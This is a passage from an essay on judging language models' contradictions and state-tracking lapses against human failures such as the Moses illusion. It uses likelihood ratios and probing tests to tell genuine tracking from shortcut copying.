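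The philosopher James Joyce proved that such a believer could always be more accurate, whatever the truth is, by holding some coherent set of beliefs instead. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the key is in Box 2, the beliefs above have an inaccuracy of $0.25^2 + 0.5^2 \approx 0.31$, while the coherent pair 0.625 and 0.375 has about 0.28. If the key is elsewhere, the figures are about 0.81 and 0.78. The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, so anyone who aims at the truth has a reason to prefer coherence.

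Even if the norm applies, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model trained for truthfulness may contradict itself because it fails to meet the norm or because it accurately learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these causes by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

Contradictory training text is a weaker reason to discount a lapse that occurs within a single story. Websites may disagree about a city's population, but few stories put the same key in two boxes at once, so even a model that only predicts text will predict better if it keeps the key in one place. A contradiction can also be evidence without breaking a norm. A boiler isn't irrational when its two temperature gauges disagree, but the disagreement shows that at least one gauge is wrong or that they measure different things. Similarly, two conflicting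 answers about the key are evidence against the model using a single record to answer both questions.

### What readers miss

Most psychologists think people have situation models, yet people often miss contradictions. Ferreira and colleagues argued in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that the meaning people get from a sentence often differs from its actual meaning. For example, after reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", people often believe that Anna dressed the baby, although grammatically she dressed herself. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare this way of reading to the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. Later studies gave mixed support to the theory's more specific claims.

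The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although it was Noah who built the Ark. In the original study by Erickson and Mattson, people fell for such questions 52.3% of the time despite knowing the relevant facts. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". People still chose the wrong answer to about half of the distorted questions, even when they could later name the right person. In another experiment, the chance to earn up to €12 reduced errors by only 16%. People probably accept a partial match between the question and what they remember. Moses is similar enough to Noah for this to happen, but the illusion disappears if the question names Nixon.

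People also miss contradictions within a text. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, used stories that make readers slow down at the contradictory sentence. When asked whether that sentence was consistent with the story, readers missed almost half of the contradictions. But when asked the same sentences as direct questions, they answered about as accurately as they did for consistent stories, so they apparently knew the earlier fact and failed to apply it. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, had people judge every sentence of a story. People overlooked at least 40% of the contradictions, and illustrating the earlier fact with a picture didn't help.

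Other misses may come from missing information. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* reports that people who overlooked a contradiction in a short paragraph often recalled at most one of the two statements afterwards, or explained the conflict away. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* likewise distinguishes between children failing to represent one of the statements and failing to compare them. People's confidence does not reliably show which has happened. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein told readers to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences, and some who missed them still rated their understanding as high.

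Given these results, failing to notice a contradiction should not count against a model that answers correctly when asked about the fact. The results also weaken the case against several models that rated contradictory stories as almost as coherent as consistent ones. Dismissing such errors as mere performance errors in people while counting them as incompetence in models would be a double standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds by an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that the gap between human competence and performance may be smaller than linguists assume. If so, researchers should count the errors of both people and models under matched conditions.

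Human lapses don't excuse every model lapse. People answer direct questions about one moved object fairly well, so the Moses illusion doesn't excuse a model that fails them. Forgetting an earlier page can excuse a human reader, but not a model that has the whole text available to its attention. OLMo 2's answer that Marta expects the wine to be in the garage, after she moved it to the fridge herself, is also not a near miss like those in the Moses illusion.

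An error that no person would make doesn't by itself show that a model lacks an internal representation. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method can't be general because it differs from the one people use. A lapse should count against a model if it shows that the model's method works only in a narrow range of cases, whether or not people make the same mistake.

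### Two programs with nearly the same score

Two hypothetical programs answer questions about where objects are. The tracker updates a record after every change and gets each update right 98% of the time. If one bad update spoils the record for good, the tracker's chance of answering correctly after $n$ updates is $0.98^n$, or about 82% after 10 updates and 36% after 50. The copier ignores the changes and repeats the initial state, so it scores 80% on a test where 80% of the questions are about objects that are still where they started.

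| Questions | Tracker | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| All, after 10 updates | 82% | 80% |
| Objects that never moved, after 10 updates | 82% | 100% |
| Objects that moved, after 10 updates | 82% | 0% |
| All, after 50 updates | 36% | 80% |

After 10 updates, the overall scores are almost identical. After 50, the copier does much better if 80% of the objects in question still haven't moved. A researcher who looked only at the averages would therefore prefer the copier, even though it tracks nothing.

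A likelihood ratio shows how much each answer should count. It is the probability of the answer if the program is a tracker, divided by its probability if the program is a copier:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{tracker})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{copier})}$$

A researcher's new odds on the tracker are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A more realistic assumption is that the copier is right by luck for about 5% of the objects that moved and wrong for about 1% of those that didn't.

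| Answer after 10 updates | If tracker | If copier | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, object moved | 0.82 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Wrong, object moved | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Right, object never moved | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Wrong, object never moved | 0.18 | 0.01 | 18 |

If a program gets four out of five questions about moved objects right, the evidence favours the tracker over the copier by about 14,000 to 1, despite the lapse. A score of 80 out of 100 on randomly chosen questions gives a ratio of only 0.91, which is almost no evidence either way. A wrong answer about an object that never moved even favours the tracker, because a copier would rarely make that mistake.

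The content of a wrong answer is also informative. Suppose the key moves from Box 1 to Box 2, then to Box 3, then to Box 4. A model that just copies the first location it read would answer "Box 1", while a model that missed only the last update would answer "Box 3".

The ratio compares only the two explanations that went into it. The last-box rule would also get most of the moved objects right, so we need other questions to rule it out, such as Kim and Schuster's MoveContents items. The questions also have to come from separate stories. Otherwise a single bad update could cause several wrong answers, and multiplying their ratios would count the same mistake more than once.

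### Testing a particular lapse

The easiest thing to check is whether errors grow with the number of updates. Going from 10 updates to 50 should raise the tracker's error rate from 18% to 64%, while replacing "key" with "spanner" should make no difference. A program that relies on familiar wording should show the opposite pattern. More updates usually mean a longer text with more distractions, which could also confuse a shortcut. Researchers can control for this by keeping the length fixed and varying only how many updates affect the object in question. Even then, a model that works out the state on demand may fail more often as the relevant updates increase, so growth alone doesn't show that it kept a record while reading. New wording may also make the task itself harder, as the rearranged alphabet showed, so a model that tracks well could still fail when the wording changes.

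Researchers with access to the activations can also check whether the decoded state matches the wrong answer. If it does, the model may have recorded the situation incorrectly, but a probe at the final token may only have read the answer the model is about to give. They should therefore read the state before the question if possible, then run Harding's correction test.

A reminder can show whether a model has lost a fact or failed to apply it. After a character's eyes change colour, a researcher might ask what colour they were in the opening chapter, as Singer and colleagues did when they turned their sentences into questions. If the model answers correctly, it can still recover the fact, though perhaps only by going back to the text. A reminder such as "check your answer" also hints that something is wrong, which may prompt the model to switch answers. Giving the same reminder after correct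 answers would show whether this happens. A failed reminder doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, since people kept falling for the Moses question even with the right response in front of them.

The most demanding test is whether researchers predicted the lapse from a known mechanism. Tang and colleagues did this when they used the removal tag to predict which objects a model would wrongly leave out. Such a prediction is much better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards, but it doesn't by itself show whether the lapse counts against the representation. In the transformer trained on modular addition, memorised answers interfered with a general method that was already there. The removal tag, by contrast, seems to be part of how the model normally handles removal, so the errors it causes count against the method itself.
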